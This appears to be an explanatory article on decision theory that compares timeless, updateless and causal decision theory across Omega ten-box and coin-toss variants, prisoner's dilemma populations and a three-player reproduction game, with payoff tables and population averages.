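In the ten-box problem, TDT agents can use their differences without knowing who was simulated. Suppose each agent has a favourite number, either 1 or 2, fixed by an arbitrary calculation on its own code, and always takes that box. If the simulated agent's favourite is 1, the lowest-numbered box it never takes is box 2, so the money is there. If its favourite is 2, the money is in box 1. A player therefore wins if its favourite differs from the simulated agent's, which happens about half the time. A CDT player who doesn't know the simulated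 agent's favourite can do no better. But this fails if Omega adds up the choices of many TDT agents, because they never take box 3 and CDT players can find the money there. The author and a commenter found that small changes in what Omega simulates and reveals raised the TDT player's best chance of winning from 10% to 50%, 91% or nearly 100%.

### A coin decides whom Omega simulates

We can remove the apparent bias against TDT by having Omega toss a fair coin in the first problem. On heads it simulates a CDT agent and on tails a TDT agent, and it doesn't reveal the result. The payoffs are:

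| Player | Heads (CDT agent simulated) | Tails (TDT agent simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT, takes both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |
| **TDT, takes one box** | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

One comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* puts the CDT average at $500,500, but the stated payoffs give $501,000. The gap is therefore still $1,000.

Omega now treats the two theories alike, and CDT agents still earn more. TDT agents can't earn more by taking both boxes, since both simulated agents would then two-box and everyone would get $1,000. More generally, if Omega simulates a TDT agent with probability *t* and a CDT agent otherwise, TDT players average *t* × $1,000,000 by one-boxing, and CDT players average $1,000 more. One-boxing is still better for a TDT player as long as *t* is above 0.001.

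One participant argued that CDT is still the theory making the mistake. Suppose each theory can recommend either choice:

| What the two theories recommend | Average for the one-boxer | Average for the two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| **Both recommend one-boxing** | $1,000,000 each | n/a |
| **One recommends each** | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **Both recommend two-boxing** | n/a | $1,000 each |

A theory's own followers get $499,000 more if it recommends one-boxing, whatever the other theory recommends. On this view, CDT agents lose $499,000 by taking both boxes, and TDT agents lose even more because CDT agents take both. A causal theorist will accept the figures but deny that they bear on a player's choice, since no player can change what its theory recommends or what Omega has already simulated.

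*Sneaky Strategies for TDT* also considers a TDT agent that refuses to let any rival do better. In the original first problem, it would take both boxes so that it and the CDT players all got $1,000. It would give up $999,000 to deprive a CDT player of $1,000,000. The author suggested that an agent might accept this cost if it expected TDT to spread faster as a result, but found the idea dizzying and rather unfriendly. A commenter replied that an agent would be right to two-box if it valued holding back its rivals that highly, and right to take the million otherwise, so neither choice would show a fault in TDT.

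### A population of cooperators and a few defectors

This pattern can arise without Omega. Suppose 99% of a large population follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and 1% follows CDT. Randomly paired agents play one prisoner's dilemma without knowing what kind of agent they face. A lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0.

The CDT agents defect. The UDT agents treat their choices as linked, so they compare cooperating together with defecting together:

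UDT agents if they all cooperate = 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97

UDT agents if they all defect = 1

They therefore cooperate, and the CDT agents benefit:

CDT agents = 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96

Everyone has the same options and draws opponents from the same population, and nobody predicts or simulates anybody. The CDT agents still earn far more in any mixed population where the UDT agents cooperate. UDT agents cooperate when their share of the population, *u*, is more than a third (3*u* > 1). They then average 3*u*, while the CDT agents average 1 + 4*u*.

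The ranking changes if we compare whole populations, or let the players recognise each other so that UDT agents can defect against CDT agents:

| Population | UDT average | CDT average |
|---|---|---|
| **All UDT** | 3 | n/a |
| **99% UDT, players can't recognise each other** | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| **99% UDT, players can recognise each other** | 2.98 | 1 |
| **All CDT** | n/a | 1 |

A defender of UDT can compare the CDT agents to a natural hazard and say that UDT agents who cooperate despite a few of them still earn more than they would if everyone defected. This is true if the CDT agents would be there whatever policy the UDT agents followed. But if someone added them because UDT agents could be relied on to cooperate, the policy of cooperating attracts defectors, and UDT agents may have reason to adopt a different one. Anyone building a single agent to enter the population also has a reason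 to build a defector, since it would earn 4.96 and a cooperator would earn 2.97, though if all the builders did this, every agent would earn 1. In 2023, Wei Dai still listed mixed populations of this kind among the open problems.

### Three players and their descendants

In August 2011, another LessWrong post described a game that seemed to be a problem for TDT even when agents could read each other's code. Omega repeatedly draws three agents from a population, and each one cooperates or defects. Cooperating gives each of the other two agents three children and the cooperator none. Defecting gives the defector two children and the others none. Children follow the same theory as their parent, and each agent wants only as many children of its own as possible.

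CDT agents always defect. A TDT agent cooperates if at least one of the other players is also a TDT agent:

| Players | Children of each TDT agent | Children of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Three TDT agents** | 6 | n/a |
| **Two TDT agents, one defector** | 3 | 8 |
| **One TDT agent, two defectors** | 2 | 2 |
| **Three defectors** | n/a | 2 |

With one defector present, the two TDT agents cooperate because three children are better than the two they would have if they both defected. But this gives the defector eight. If *t* is the share of TDT agents in a large population, the average numbers of children are:

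TDT agent = 6*t* + 2(1 − *t*)²

Defector = 2 + 6*t*²

These are equal when *t* is one half. Below that share, TDT agents have more children, and above it defectors do, so the population settles at half TDT agents and half defectors, with an average of 3.5 children per agent. A population of only TDT agents would average 6. If defecting instead gives 200 children and cooperating gives 201 to each of the others, defectors end up outnumbering TDT agents 100 to 1.

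A simpler program does better than both. It cooperates only when both other players are copies of itself, and it eventually takes over any population that contains all three types.

*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a follow-up from September 2011, attributes the result to a mismatch between the agents' aims and the test. The agents cared only about their immediate children and did well by that standard, but the earlier post judged them by their long-run share of the population. If they also care about distant descendants, they will cooperate only when both other players follow TDT, since helping a defector fills later generations with defectors. A TDT agent then averages 2 + 4*t*² children and a defector only 2, so TDT agents take over the population. They also do at least as well as the simpler program.

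The follow-up describes limits to this solution. If Omega handed out money or pleasure instead of children, cooperating alongside a defector would remain the best choice even in the long run, and the defector would keep getting more. The far-sighted strategy may also fail if agents expect the game to end soon or care much less about later generations than about the next one.

The result also depends on whether agents can recognize each other. Suppose the payoffs in the two-player population are numbers of children, and players still can't tell each other apart, so UDT agents can't exclude defectors. Far-sighted UDT agents still cooperate, because they have more descendants that way than if they all defected. CDT agents, who defect, have more children than UDT agents do, until UDT agents make up only about a third of the population. UDT agents then stop cooperating, and everyone averages one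 child.

No strategy can win in every population. Imagine two kinds of program, each of which cooperates only with its own copies. If either kind makes up nearly the whole population, any other program will do worse than the majority. No program can be of both kinds, so every program will do worse than the majority in at least one of these populations.

### Earnings as a test of a theory

These cases make it harder to defend TDT or UDT by pointing to how much their followers earn. In the coin variant, TDT agents earn less than CDT agents but still do as well as they could. CDT agents average $501,000, but their way of reasoning loses them money, since they would get $1,000,000 if both theories recommended one-boxing. Which theory wins on earnings can therefore depend on whether we compare an agent's earnings with its rivals' or with what it could have earned.

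*Problematic Problems for TDT* also reverses Yudkowsky's argument that other agents would choose to imitate a timeless one. If a TDT agent expected only problems like the two in the post, it would apparently want to become a CDT agent. One reply was that the simulated agent would also switch to CDT and two-box, so Omega would leave the opaque box empty. That holds if the simulation begins before the switch. But if Omega always simulates an agent that still follows TDT when it enters the room, a player who switches beforehand gets $1,001,000.

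The best theory to follow depends on how often each problem comes up. Suppose a fraction *f* of an agent's problems are ordinary Newcomb problems with an exact simulation, and the rest are instances of the first problematic problem. A TDT agent gets $1,000,000 every time. A CDT agent averages $1,001,000 − *f* × $1,000,000, so it earns less than the TDT agent whenever *f* is above 0.001. If the rest are ten-box problems instead, the TDT agent earns more only when *f* is above about 0.47.

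One participant thought it was more important to find out which problems agents will face than to define fairness. Since nobody knows this yet, he argued that we should not commit our future decisions to any formal theory, and should remain able to keep reasoning about which theory to use.
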